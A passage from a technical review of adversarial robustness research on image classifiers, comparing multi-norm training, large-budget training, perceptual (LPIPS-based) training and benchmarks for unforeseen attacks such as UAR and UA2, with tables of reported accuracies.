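| MSD | 81.1 | 44.9 | 3.2 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 43.9 | 306 |
| E-AT | 81.9 | 43.0 | 5.1 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 | 160 |
| RAMP | 81.2 | 46.0 | 2.1 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 44.6 | not given |

Every method reduces robust accuracy at 8/255, so each would lower a network's position on RobustBench even though it multiplies the network's union accuracy by six or seven. RAMP has the smallest reduction and the highest union accuracy, but its lead of 0.6 points over MAX is no larger than the spread between runs.

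*S2O* (2026) extends RAMP with a penalty based on statistics of the network's weights. The paper reports state-of-the-art union accuracy at two less common sets of budgets, one with L-infinity at 2/255 and one with L2 at 1.5.

Researchers have also begun to combine norms in certified training. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) trains networks to be provably robust under both L2 and L-infinity. It points out that the separate scores reveal little about union accuracy, the share of images on which a network is robust in both norms. If a network is robust on half the images in each norm, its union accuracy can range from 0%, if the two halves do not overlap, to 50%, if they are the same images.

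#### The price for a top-ranked network

Fine-tuning with E-AT lowers the score at 8/255 more for networks that start with a higher score. Croce and Hein fine-tuned five L-infinity-trained networks this way for three epochs and tested them on 1,000 images.

| Network | 8/255 before | 8/255 after | Union after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (Engstrom and colleagues) | 50.9 | 46.0 | 43.4 |
| WideResNet-34-20 (Gowal and colleagues) | 56.6 | 49.3 | 46.2 |
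| WideResNet-28-10 (Carmon and colleagues) | 59.1 | 52.6 | 48.7 |
| WideResNet-28-10 (Gowal and colleagues) | 62.9 | 53.9 | 50.1 |
| WideResNet-70-16 (Gowal and colleagues) | 65.6 | 54.3 | 51.2 |

The last network held the 2020 record on the leaderboard. After fine-tuning, it would be close to the average of the 98 models there.

The networks ranked in the same order after fine-tuning as they had at 8/255. The gap between the first and last fell by about half, from 14.7 points at 8/255 to 7.8 points in union accuracy. These networks also differ in size and training data, though, and either could explain the pattern. The two WideResNet-28-10 networks make a fairer pair, since both used extra data. They started 3.8 points apart and ended 1.4 points apart. When Jiang and Singh fine-tuned the same two with RAMP, the union accuracies were 52.7% and 52.9%.

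### Attacks outside all three norms

Croce and Hein also tested WideResNet-28-10 networks against eight attacks that were not used to train any of them. Each attack optimises its change for the individual image. Gabor noise is a striped pattern, the elastic attack warps the image, and the JPEG attack alters the image in its compressed form. The figures are accuracies on 1,000 images.

| Attack | Ordinary | L-infinity-trained | E-AT |
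|---|---|---|---|
| 18 pixels, any change | 0.1 | 7.3 | 39.5 |
| Patch of 5 × 5 pixels | 8.1 | 21.6 | 37.7 |
| Frame one pixel wide | 2.6 | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| JPEG | 0.0 | 5.1 | 38.7 |
| Fog | 47.3 | 36.0 | 34.8 |
| Snow | 3.9 | 35.9 | 33.4 |
| Gabor noise | 35.0 | 52.5 | 50.2 |
| Elastic | 0.2 | 59.4 | 58.6 |
| All eight (union) | 0.0 | 2.0 | 15.9 |

Croce and Hein conclude that multi-norm training generalises to some extent beyond the threat models it uses. E-AT did better than training on L-infinity alone against JPEG and the three attacks that change few pixels, which resemble L1 attacks, but slightly worse against the other four. The fog attack succeeded more often against both robust networks than against the ordinary one.

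Jiang and Singh ran a similar test with six attacks on networks of the same design. RAMP had the highest union accuracy, 26.1%, followed by MAX with 24.4% and E-AT with 21.9%. Among the networks trained on a single norm, L-infinity training did best with 19.1%, ahead of L2 with 16.2% and L1 with 12.8%. Croce and Hein had found the opposite order, with 2.0% for L-infinity, 4.5% for L2 and 8.6% for L1. The two tests used different attacks and strengths, and Croce and Hein had looked for strengths at which their models would differ. Training on several norms had an advantage in both tests, but the results don't give a consistent ranking of the three norms as preparation for unforeseen attacks.

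### One network at many budgets

The most detailed comparison for larger L-infinity budgets is in *MMA Training* by Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018). They object to using one budget for every image, because some images lie much closer to another class than others. Their method, max-margin adversarial training, gives each image its own budget. It estimates the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer, whose size is the image's margin, and trains on the image with that perturbation added. It stops trying to increase the margin once it reaches a cap. If the network already misclassifies an image, the method trains on it unmodified.

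They compared this method with PGD training at fixed budgets. An image counted as robust only if the network still classified it correctly under 10 runs of PGD on the network itself and 310 attacks built on other networks. In the table, the number after each method is the training budget or the cap, and all budgets are in units of 1/255.

| Training | Clean | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
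| PGD, 8 | 85.14 | 67.73 | 46.47 | 26.63 | 12.33 | 1.56 | 0.22 |
| PGD, 16 | 68.86 | 57.99 | 46.09 | 33.64 | 22.73 | 7.01 | 1.54 |
| PGD, 24 | 10.90 | 10.60 | 10.34 | 10.11 | 10.00 | 9.69 | 8.68 |
| PGD, 24, gradual | 58.36 | 49.05 | 41.13 | 32.10 | 23.76 | 9.66 | 3.11 |
| Max-margin, 12 | 88.59 | 67.96 | 43.42 | 24.07 | 11.45 | 1.43 | 0.16 |
| Max-margin, 32 | 84.36 | 64.82 | 47.18 | 31.49 | 18.91 | 4.77 | 0.81 |
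| TRADES | 84.92 | 70.96 | 52.92 | 33.04 | 18.23 | 3.57 | 0.69 |

The standard test barely distinguishes the network trained at 8/255, which scores 46.47%, from the one trained at 16/255, which scores 46.09%. When the attack budget is raised to 16/255, the network trained at 16/255 is almost twice as accurate as the other, but it is 16 percentage points less accurate on unmodified images.

Some of the gain from a better training method carried over to larger budgets. The TRADES network beat the network trained with PGD at 8/255 by 6.5 points on the standard test and by 5.9 points at 16/255. Ding and colleagues downloaded the TRADES network instead of training it themselves, so other differences may contribute to these gaps. TRADES did better than the max-margin network with a cap of 32 at budgets up to 12/255, and worse from 16/255 onwards.

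The max-margin method was also much less sensitive to the perturbation limit used in training. With a cap of 32/255, far beyond what any of these networks can withstand, it still produced a network with 84% clean accuracy, while ordinary PGD training at 24/255 produced one no better than guessing.

### Why training at a large budget fails

Sharma and Chen had seen the same collapse on MNIST. Retraining worked at budgets up to 0.3, but at 0.4 the network had 11.35% accuracy on both clean and attacked digits. That is the share of 1s in the MNIST test set, so the network had probably learned to classify every digit as a 1. They found the failure understandable, since perturbations of that size are clearly visible.

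Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, showed that a network could be robust at 0.4 even though training from random weights had not produced one, so visibility was not the reason for the failure. They took a network trained at 0.3 and trained it for five more epochs at 0.4. It then correctly classified 98% of clean digits and 90% of digits attacked at 0.4. Changing the architecture, optimiser or learning rate when training from random weights at 0.4 made little difference, and starting from an ordinary trained network didn't help either.

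Ding and colleagues offer an explanation in terms of margins. If the training budget is smaller than an image's margin, lowering the loss at that budget raises a lower bound on the margin. If the budget is larger, training raises only an upper bound, so the margin itself may not grow. Early in training, nearly every margin is close to zero, so a large budget exceeds the margin of almost every image. In one of their L2 experiments, 37.8% of the training images they sampled still had margins below 0.05 after PGD training at a fixed budget of 2.5, compared with 20.4% after max-margin training.

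This suggests starting with a small budget. Ding and colleagues increased the budget in equal steps from zero over the first 50 epochs (the "gradual" row in the table above). At 24/255, this raised clean accuracy from 10.90% to 58.36%.

Shaeiri and colleagues tried gradual schedules on CIFAR-10 without success, but their two-stage method worked. A ResNet-50 trained at 8/255 had 87% clean accuracy, 53% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 18% at 16/255. After five more epochs at 16/255, these figures were 75%, 56% and 32%. Going straight from 8/255 to 32/255 gave only 33% clean accuracy and 16% robust accuracy at 32/255.

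They measured these figures with 200-step PGD, which can overstate a network's accuracy under attack. In their own MNIST results, a network trained at 0.5 appeared to have 80% accuracy at that budget, although the grey-image argument rules out anything better than guessing. Using more, smaller attack steps reduced the measured accuracy to 30%, and a further change to the attack reduced it to below 20%.

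### Stability only where the class seems unchanged

Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, describe a further problem with large budgets. At 16/255, an attack on a robust network may make a picture of a frog look partly like a deer, but in standard adversarial training the network must still label it "frog". Addepalli and colleagues argue that this conflict lowers clean accuracy.

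Their method, oracle-aligned adversarial training or OA-AT, allows the network's answer to move when the picture seems to have changed. The "oracle" is the label a person would give. With a target of 16/255, training goes as follows:

1. The budget stays at 4/255 for the first quarter of training and then rises steadily to 16/255.
2. Up to 12/255, the network must give nearly the same output for the attacked image as for the original.
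3. Above 12/255, the method alternates between two kinds of attack. The first is an ordinary gradient attack, on the assumption that it may change what the picture shows. The network's target is a mixture of its output on the original and its output on an even more strongly attacked version, so an image that has moved towards "deer" may get an answer that is partly "deer".
4. The other kind of attack raises the loss while keeping the image perceptually close to the original. It measures closeness with LPIPS, a distance based on a network's internal responses that tends to agree with human judgements of similarity. Here the network must again give the same output as for the original.

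No person labels any of the altered images. The network being trained supplies both the substitute for a human answer and the perceptual distance.

Addepalli and colleagues compared OA-AT with four other methods on a ResNet-18. AWP is TRADES with an extra step that perturbs the network's weights during training, and FAT stops each attack early. The scores at 8/255 come from AutoAttack and those at 16/255 from GAMA, a strong gradient attack.

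| Method | Training budget | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 81.12 | 48.58 | 15.77 |
| PGD | 16/255 | 64.93 | 46.21 | 26.73 |
| FAT | 8/255 | 84.36 | 48.14 | 15.18 |
| FAT | 16/255 | 75.27 | 47.34 | 22.93 |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53 | 49.42 | 19.27 |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30 | 35.12 | 10.10 |
| AWP | 8/255 | 80.47 | 49.87 | 19.66 |
| AWP | 16/255 | 71.63 | 40.55 | 15.92 |
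| OA-AT | up to 16/255 | 80.24 | 50.88 | 22.73 |

The four networks trained at 8/255 rank in the same order when tested at 8/255 and at 16/255, with wider gaps at 16/255. The two rankings no longer match when the comparison includes networks trained at different budgets. PGD training at 16/255 gives the best score at 16/255 but one of the lower scores at 8/255. TRADES and AWP score worse at 16/255 when trained at 16/255 than when trained at 8/255.

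OA-AT, the 2022 leaderboard entry mentioned earlier, trains for twice the standard budget without the usual loss of clean accuracy. On a WideResNet-34-10, it reached 58.04% at 8/255, compared with 56.17% for AWP. This was the highest score for that architecture without extra images.

The gain over AWP was 1.9 points under L-infinity attacks at 8/255, and it was larger under other norms, at 3.4 points for L2 attacks with a budget of 0.5 and 8.4 points for L1 attacks with a budget of 5. The larger training budget may explain much of the L2 and L1 gains, since the 16/255 ball contains many L2 and L1 perturbations that the 8/255 ball does not.

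Addepalli and colleagues tested what the two oracle-based steps contributed by training the ResNet-18 without them. Accuracy at 16/255 rose from 22.73% to 24.93%, but clean accuracy fell from 80.24% to 77.16% and accuracy at 8/255 fell by about a point. The lower score at 16/255 is better if the extra images that the network trained without these steps gets "right" really do look like another class. Accuracy under attack can't show whether they do, so Addepalli and colleagues prefer to test at 16/255 with two attacks that use no gradients, which they consider less likely to change the class. Under those attacks, OA-AT scored 29.56% and AWP 27.20%. Their evidence for the claim about class changes is a set of example images, not a study of people.

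### Limits of the controlled comparisons

Researchers who train every network themselves usually train small ones. Most of the figures above come from a ResNet-18 trained without extra images, and the larger networks were mostly fine-tuned for only a few epochs. No network in these experiments was trained on several norms with the hundreds of millions of synthetic images used to set the recent records. More data might reduce the drop in accuracy at 8/255 if, as Tramèr and Boneh's results suggested, part of it comes from poor generalisation.

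Many of the differences are also small compared with the noise. Croce and Hein averaged three runs for the networks they trained from scratch, and Jiang and Singh averaged five. The standard deviations in union accuracy are mostly between 0.4 and 0.8 points, about the size of the gaps between RAMP, MAX and MSD. The tables on larger budgets give a single figure per network, with no spread. Several of the tests used 1,000 images, for which an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 points. Testing every network on the same images makes comparisons between them somewhat more precise. The large effects, such as 6% against 50% accuracy under L1 attacks, are too big to be explained by noise.

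Nobody has shown that budgets of 8/255 in L-infinity, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1 are equally demanding. An L-infinity-trained network seems to have almost no robustness to L1 attacks at a budget of 12, but a WideResNet-34-10 trained with AWP kept 37.3% accuracy when Addepalli and colleagues set the L1 budget to 5.

Jiang and Singh found that the hardest norm depends on the budgets. With the usual three budgets, L-infinity attacks lower RAMP's accuracy most. L1 became the hardest norm when they reduced the L-infinity budget to 2/255, and L2 became the hardest when they raised the L2 budget to 1.5. With this larger L2 budget, E-AT had a union accuracy of 25.5%, compared with 35.6% for MAX and 37.1% for RAMP. E-AT never trains on L2 attacks, and 1.5 is well beyond the radius of 0.61 that the convex-hull argument covers.

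## Experiments with spatial, perceptual and unforeseen perturbations

A network that resists attacks in several norms may still fail on changes that no norm ball covers. Tilting a camera slightly changes nearly every pixel value in the picture, many by far more than 8 steps, but the picture still shows the same thing. Researchers have attacked L-infinity-trained networks with rotations, warps, colour changes, artificial snow and other effects. The trained networks usually do better than undefended ones, but undefended networks often score close to zero, so a network can beat them and still get most images wrong.

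### Why a one-pixel shift leaves the ball

Shifting an image by one pixel gives each position the value its neighbour had. The L-infinity distance between the two versions is therefore at least the largest difference between neighbouring values along the direction of the shift. The shifted image can stay within the budget of 8 only if the original has no sharp edges. If a value of 200 sits next to a value of 50 at the edge of an aeroplane's wing, for example, the shift changes one of them by 150, almost 19 times the budget.

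In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) scaled, rotated and shifted every image in the CIFAR-10 test set and plotted the L1, L2 and L-infinity distances between each altered image and its original. No altered image was close enough to its original to count as a valid attack under the norm-ball threat models, although people would find the pairs very similar.

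### Rotations and shifts

An attacker limited to rotating and shifting an image chooses only an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels on CIFAR-10, and filled the empty corners with black. They tried every combination of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, or 775 versions of each image, and counted the network as wrong if it misclassified any of them. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly.

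| Training | Clean | One random change | Worst shift | Worst rotation | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.62 | 60.93 | 66.17 | 24.71 | 2.80 |
| L-infinity attacks | 80.21 | 58.33 | 59.02 | 20.98 | 6.02 |
| Random rotations and shifts | 90.02 | 90.92 | 79.01 | 76.33 | 58.90 |
| Worst of ten rotations and shifts | 91.34 | 92.35 | 83.01 | 81.82 | 69.17 |

L-infinity training doubled accuracy against the worst combination of shift and rotation, but only to 6%. Against shifts or rotations alone, the L-infinity network was less accurate than the ordinary one, mainly because its clean accuracy was lower. L-infinity training made almost no difference to the share of originally correct images that a network still classified correctly. Under the worst shift, that share was 71% for the ordinary network and 74% for the L-infinity network, and under the worst rotation it was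 27% and 26%. On MNIST, however, L-infinity training cut accuracy against combinations from 26.02% to 1.20%.

The last row shows that a network can become fairly robust to these changes. For each training image, Engstrom and colleagues drew ten random rotations and shifts and trained on the one with the highest loss, which lowered clean accuracy by only about one point. When they also took a vote over the network's predictions for several randomly rotated and shifted copies of each test image, accuracy against the worst combination of rotation and shift reached 82%.

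Gradient attacks are standard inside norm balls but work badly on rotations and shifts. After 200 gradient steps on the three spatial parameters, the ordinary network still appeared to have 62.69% accuracy, although ten random guesses cut it to 20.13% and the full grid to 2.80%. The attack gets stuck because the loss has many low peaks as the angle and shift vary. The same attack left the L-infinity network with 33.24% accuracy, so a tester who relied on it would have concluded that L-infinity training roughly halves spatial robustness.

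### Rotating an image and then adding noise

A real attacker can combine spatial changes with L-infinity noise. Engstrom and colleagues found that their damage roughly adds up, and took this as evidence that the two kinds of robustness are largely independent. Rowe and colleagues trained networks to withstand the combination. Their attack tries 300 rotations and shifts, keeps the most damaging one, and then runs an L-infinity attack with a budget of 0.031 on the result. This attacker can use both kinds of change at full strength, whereas Tramèr and Boneh's had to split one budget between them.

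All the networks are WideResNet-34-10s, and all but the ordinary one were trained with TRADES. "Either" means the attacker picks one kind of change for each image.

| Trained on | Clean | L-infinity | Rotation and shift | Either | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified images | 93.68 | 0.00 | 25.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| L-infinity | 84.92 | 53.01 | 18.51 | 10.55 | 3.52 |
| Rotation and shift | 94.91 | 0.00 | 81.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
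| Either | 84.72 | 50.66 | 77.39 | 49.86 | 14.25 |
| Both together | 82.77 | 39.84 | 68.01 | 38.62 | 19.40 |
| A random choice of the three attacks | 83.65 | 49.45 | 76.01 | 49.17 | 35.33 |

In this study, the L-infinity network did worse than the ordinary one against rotations and shifts, whereas Engstrom and colleagues had found it slightly better. The ordinary network kept 26% accuracy in this study and 3% in theirs. Both differences are probably due to the different networks and grids used. The L-infinity network stayed below 20% in both studies.

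Training on whichever single attack was worse, L-infinity or rotation and shift, lowered L-infinity accuracy by only 2.4 points and raised accuracy against rotations and shifts by 59 points. But that network's accuracy fell to 14.25% when the attacker used both. Picking one of three attacks at random for each training image (L-infinity alone, rotation and shift alone, or both) gave the best accuracy against the combination. Surprisingly, this was 16 points better than training on the combination.

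Rowe and colleagues also proved that no linear classifier can beat guessing against the combined attack in Tramèr and Boneh's artificial task, which has one strong feature and many weak ones. The attacker may move the strong feature to any of d/8 positions, where d is the number of features, so there are 384 positions when d is 3,072. To use the strong feature, a linear classifier has to put weight on all of them, so it also counts the weak features in the other 383. The L-infinity attacker flips the average of each weak feature from at least +0.018 to −0.018 or lower. Together these weak features contribute about −6.9, while the strong feature contributes only +1. The theorem doesn't cover deep networks, and the last row of the table shows that they can do better than a linear classifier would.

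### A distance learned from a neural network

Instead of adding one kind of change after another, a defender could try to train on everything that looks nearly the same to a person. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, did this with LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), the distance that OA-AT also uses. Zhang and colleagues introduced it in 2018, and computing it takes four steps:

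1. Run both pictures through the classifier and record the output of each layer. At every position, a layer produces a list of numbers, one per filter.
2. Scale each list to length 1, so that the pattern of responses counts and their strength doesn't.
3. Divide each layer's numbers by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate.
4. Join all the numbers for a picture x into one long list φ(x), and measure the ordinary L2 distance between the two lists.

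$$d(x_1, x_2) = \|\phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2)\|_2$$

The original LPIPS also has weights fitted to human judgements of similarity, which Laidlaw and colleagues left out.

#### Attack and training

The attacker looks for a picture x̃ that lies within an LPIPS distance ε of the original x and that the classifier gets wrong. Clipping each pixel can't enforce this limit, because the distance depends on the whole picture at once. The stronger of their two attacks, the Lagrangian perceptual attack or LPA, adds a penalty for going too far. It maximises

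$$\mathcal{L}(f(\tilde{x}), y) - \lambda \max\left(0,\; d(\tilde{x}, x) - \epsilon\right)$$

where 𝓛 is the lead of the best wrong class over the right one. The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows steadily outside it. The attack starts with λ = 0.01 and climbs the gradient. Whenever the result lies outside the limit, it multiplies λ by 10 and climbs again, for five rounds in all. If the last picture is still too far away, a final step pulls it back.

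Perceptual adversarial training, or PAT, is ordinary adversarial training with a faster version of this attack, which raises λ during a single run and skips the final step. Some training pictures therefore end up slightly beyond the limit, which is harmless in training but would be unacceptable in a test. The distance can be computed with the classifier being trained or with a separate, fixed network, for which Laidlaw and colleagues used AlexNet, an older image classifier.

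#### Results on CIFAR-10

They tested ResNet-50 networks with L-infinity attacks at 8/255, L2 attacks at 1.0 (twice the usual budget), a smooth warping of the image, and a recolouring attack. The union column covers these four attacks. The last column gives accuracy under LPA, which used AlexNet to measure distance.

| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | Warp | Recolour | Union | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
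| Ordinary | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity, PGD | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity, TRADES | 84.9 | 52.5 | 23.3 | 9.2 | 60.6 | 4.6 | 0.0 |
| L2, PGD | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Worst of the four attacks | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| PAT, own distance | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
| PAT, AlexNet distance | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

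Neither L-infinity training nor PAT used the L2, warping or recolouring attacks. Averaged over those three, the PGD-trained L-infinity network had 26.2% accuracy and the two PAT networks had 50.8% and 55.1%. (The paper gives the L-infinity network's average on unseen attacks as 19.6%, apparently because it divides the sum of three accuracies by four.)

L-infinity training carried over very unevenly to other perturbations. It raised accuracy from almost nothing to 54.5% under recolouring, but only to 4.8% under warping. Its union accuracy was 1.0%.

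The recolouring attack may also be fairly easy to resist. In a later experiment on an L-infinity-trained ResNet-18, adding it to an L-infinity attack at 8/255 did not lower accuracy any further. *TaFD* (2026) proves that resisting colour changes and resisting norm-bounded noise can conflict, but L-infinity training evidently can still provide a good deal of robustness to recolouring.

PAT had higher union accuracy than training directly on all four attacks, and Laidlaw and colleagues reported that it took a quarter of the training time. However, the AlexNet version had only 28.7% accuracy at 8/255, 20 points lower than the PGD-trained L-infinity network, and its clean accuracy was also 15 points lower. It would have ranked far below average among defences on the standard test.

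On 100 classes of ImageNet, Laidlaw and colleagues added an attack on the compressed form of the image. Union accuracy was 0.5% for L-infinity training, 12.3% for L2 training and 32.5% for the better PAT network. That network had only 2.4% accuracy under LPA, so even PAT doesn't make a network robust to all the changes it trains on.

#### Fooling the distance itself

LPIPS is computed with a neural network, and neural networks have adversarial examples, so an attacker might find an image that is close to the original under LPIPS but looks clearly different to a person. Training on such images would teach the classifier to keep a label that no longer fits. LPIPS could also rate a harmless change as large, which would leave that change out of the training set.

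Laidlaw and colleagues answer with a human study. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw two pictures for one second each, with a short blank screen between them, and said whether they were the same. They called 4.1% of identical pairs different. The altered pictures came from seven attacks at three strengths. Across these combinations of attack and strength, the average LPIPS distance, when computed with AlexNet, had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different. Two of the seven attacks search inside an LPIPS limit, so the distance still tracked human judgement under at least some optimisation.

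This is only a partial answer, because both attacks search for pictures that fool the classifier, not for pictures on which LPIPS differs from human judgment. A correlation between averages can also hold even if the distance fails on many individual pictures, and the study used ImageNet photographs, which are much larger than CIFAR-10 images. A more direct test would hold the LPIPS distance fixed, search for the pictures that differ most by some other measure, and show those to people. Laidlaw and colleagues cite a 2008 method by Wang and Simoncelli that compares measures of image quality in a similar way.

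### Scoring attacks that nobody trained on

LPIPS is meant to cover changes that people barely notice. Other changes, such as snow on a camera lens, are obvious but don't stop a person from telling a cat from a truck. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test made of six attacks that a defender is not supposed to train on: L1 noise, elastic warping, changes to the JPEG-compressed image, fog, snow, and Gabor noise. The snow attack adjusts the brightness of each snowflake to make the classifier as likely as possible to err.

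To average over such different attacks, one has to decide how much fog is as hard to resist as a given amount of warping. If the warping is too weak, every network looks robust to it, and if it's too strong, none does. Kang and colleagues calibrated each attack against specialists. For an attack A at strength ε, they trained networks on A at many strengths and recorded the best accuracy any of them achieved. They call this the adversarial training accuracy, or ATA. They then chose six strengths for each attack so that the specialists' accuracies fell off in roughly the same way as for L-infinity attacks. A network's score against one attack, its UAR, is

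$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}$$

For warping on CIFAR-10, the specialists' six accuracies are 87.4, 81.3, 72.1, 58.2, 45.4 and 27.8, which add up to 372.2. A hypothetical network with accuracies of 85, 75, 55, 25, 8 and 0 has a total of 248, about 67% of the specialists' total, so its UAR is 67. The overall score, mUAR, is the average UAR over the six attacks.

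The main results are for ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes. L2 budgets are on the 0–255 scale.

| Training | Clean | UAR, L-infinity | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, 2/255 | 85.5 | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, 16/255 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, 32/255 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
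| L2, 1,200 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 46.8 |
| L2, 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |

L-infinity training at 8/255 tripled the undefended network's mUAR, but the score was still less than half that of specialists. Raising the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255 improved the L-infinity score by 6.5 points but lowered mUAR by 4.7. A developer who tested only L-infinity attacks would therefore have chosen the network with the lower mUAR.

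L2 training transferred better to unforeseen attacks than L-infinity training. The network trained at an L2 budget of 2,400 scored 13 points higher in mUAR than the one trained at an L-infinity budget of 16/255, and its clean accuracy was slightly higher. Training on L2 and L-infinity together raised the best mUAR only from 50.7 to 50.9. L2 training barely improved robustness to fog, and the robust networks that Croce and Hein later tested also failed against it.

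These scores are generous because each attack had to push the image towards one randomly chosen wrong class. Causing any wrong answer is easier, so the accuracies behind these scores are not comparable with those on RobustBench.

### The revised benchmark

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) later rewrote *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* under the same title, with new attacks and networks from as late as 2023. It now has nineteen attacks, eight of which count towards the score. JPEG, elastic warping, snow and Gabor noise remain from the old set. The new ones are these:

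- **Wood** lays a pattern of rings over the picture.
- **Glitch** cuts the picture into horizontal bars and shifts the colours within each.
- **Kaleidoscope** adds coloured polygons.
- **Pixel** makes parts of the picture blocky.

Every attack has adjustable settings with a fixed limit, and PGD searches over the settings instead of the pixels.

The new score, UA2, is the average accuracy under the eight attacks at medium strength. Kaufmann and colleagues dropped the comparison with specialists and checked the attack strengths by having people label the pictures. Raters chose the right label for 95.4% of unmodified pictures and 91.2% of attacked ones. Glitch was the hardest attack for them, at 80.2%, and they marked 16% of its pictures as corrupted or ambiguous. They scored at least 90% on the other attacks, so most of a network's errors there come from the network rather than from unrecognizable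 pictures.

The L2 budgets below are on the 0–1 scale.

| Data and network | Training | Clean | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.1 | 1.6 |
| | L-infinity, 4/255 | 63.9 | 7.9 |
| | L-infinity, 8/255 | 54.5 | 10.0 |
| | L2, 3 | 62.8 | 12.2 |
| | L2, 5 | 56.1 | 13.9 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | Ordinary | 95.8 | 7.4 |
| | L-infinity, 8/255 | 86.1 | 41.5 |
| | L2, 1 | 82.3 | 45.8 |
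| | L-infinity, 4/255, 50 million synthetic images | 92.4 | 51.5 |
| | L2, 0.5, 50 million synthetic images | 95.2 | 51.2 |

On ImageNet, L-infinity training at 8/255 raised UA2 sixfold, but the network was still wrong nine times out of ten. On CIFAR-10, training at the same budget raised UA2 from 7.4% to 41.5%, the best evidence in these studies that such training helps against unforeseen attacks. UA2 is an average over eight attacks, though, so a network that withstood four perfectly and failed completely against the rest would score 50%.

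L2 training again did better than L-infinity training, by about four points on both data sets. The advantage disappeared when the networks trained on 50 million synthetic images. The L-infinity network trained with those images scored ten points higher than the one trained without them, and its clean accuracy was also higher. The listed training budgets differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the images, but it suggests that the extra data behind the recent records at 8/255 also helps against perturbations outside the ball. All the networks in this test are older than the record networks of 2024 and 2025.

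#### High scores without adversarial training

Some networks did well without adversarial training. DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabelled images, had the highest UA2 on ImageNet, at 27.7%. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that a network can be robust to unforeseen attacks without being robust in a norm ball.

In the paper's appendix, plain PGD left DINOv2 with 15.3% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 4/255, but the two main components of AutoAttack cut this to 0.0%. The UA2 attacks also rely on plain PGD, so stronger versions might lower DINOv2's UA2 score of 27.7% considerably. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost only about five points when the AutoAttack components replaced plain PGD, so its UA2 score is easier to trust.

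L-infinity training still helped among networks of the same size. A ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network) with 89 million parameters had a UA2 of 9.7% with ordinary training and 22.3% with L-infinity training at 4/255, which lowered clean accuracy by about eight points.

PixMix mixes other images into the training pictures. On CIFAR-10, it raised the UA2 of a network trained at 8/255 from 41.4% to 47.4% and its clean accuracy from 84.3% to 87.1%. Madaan and colleagues designed a method for several norms at once that learns which noise to train on. It reached a UA2 of 51.1%, compared with 39.8% for L-infinity training.

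PAT looked less impressive here than in its own paper. On 100 ImageNet classes, its UA2 was 26.2%, only 1.2 percentage points above the best L2-trained network and 8.7 above L-infinity training at 8/255. Laidlaw and colleagues measured union accuracy instead of an average, and most of their attacks were nearly imperceptible.

### Attacks on frequencies

The JPEG attack shows most clearly how training in one norm can fail against changes made in another representation of the same image. JPEG compression uses the discrete cosine transform, which represents each 8 by 8 patch of pixels as a sum of 64 wave patterns. The attacker changes the strength of each pattern by at most a fixed amount, then converts the patterns back into pixels.

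In Kaufmann and colleagues' ImageNet test, an ordinary ResNet-50 had 0.0% accuracy under this attack. Accuracy was 6.9% with L-infinity training at 8/255 and 39.7% with L2 training. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern on their 100 classes, where accuracy was 10.8% with L-infinity training and 56.6% with L2 training.

A likely reason is that the cosine transform preserves L2 distances but not L-infinity distances. Leaving aside colour conversion and rounding, an L2 ball of pixel changes is therefore also an L2 ball of wave changes. But if an attacker changes all 64 waves by the same small amount and aligns them at one pixel, that pixel can change by about seven times as much. L-infinity training doesn't expose a network to such concentrated changes.

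### The gap between known and unknown attacks

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, tried to state mathematically when robustness carries over. The defender trains against a source threat model S, such as the 8/255 ball. The attacker uses a larger target threat model T, which contains S and other changes besides. The generalization gap is the loss under T on new images minus the loss under S on the training images. It has two parts:

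$$\text{gap} = (L_T - L_S) + (L_S - \hat{L}_S)$$

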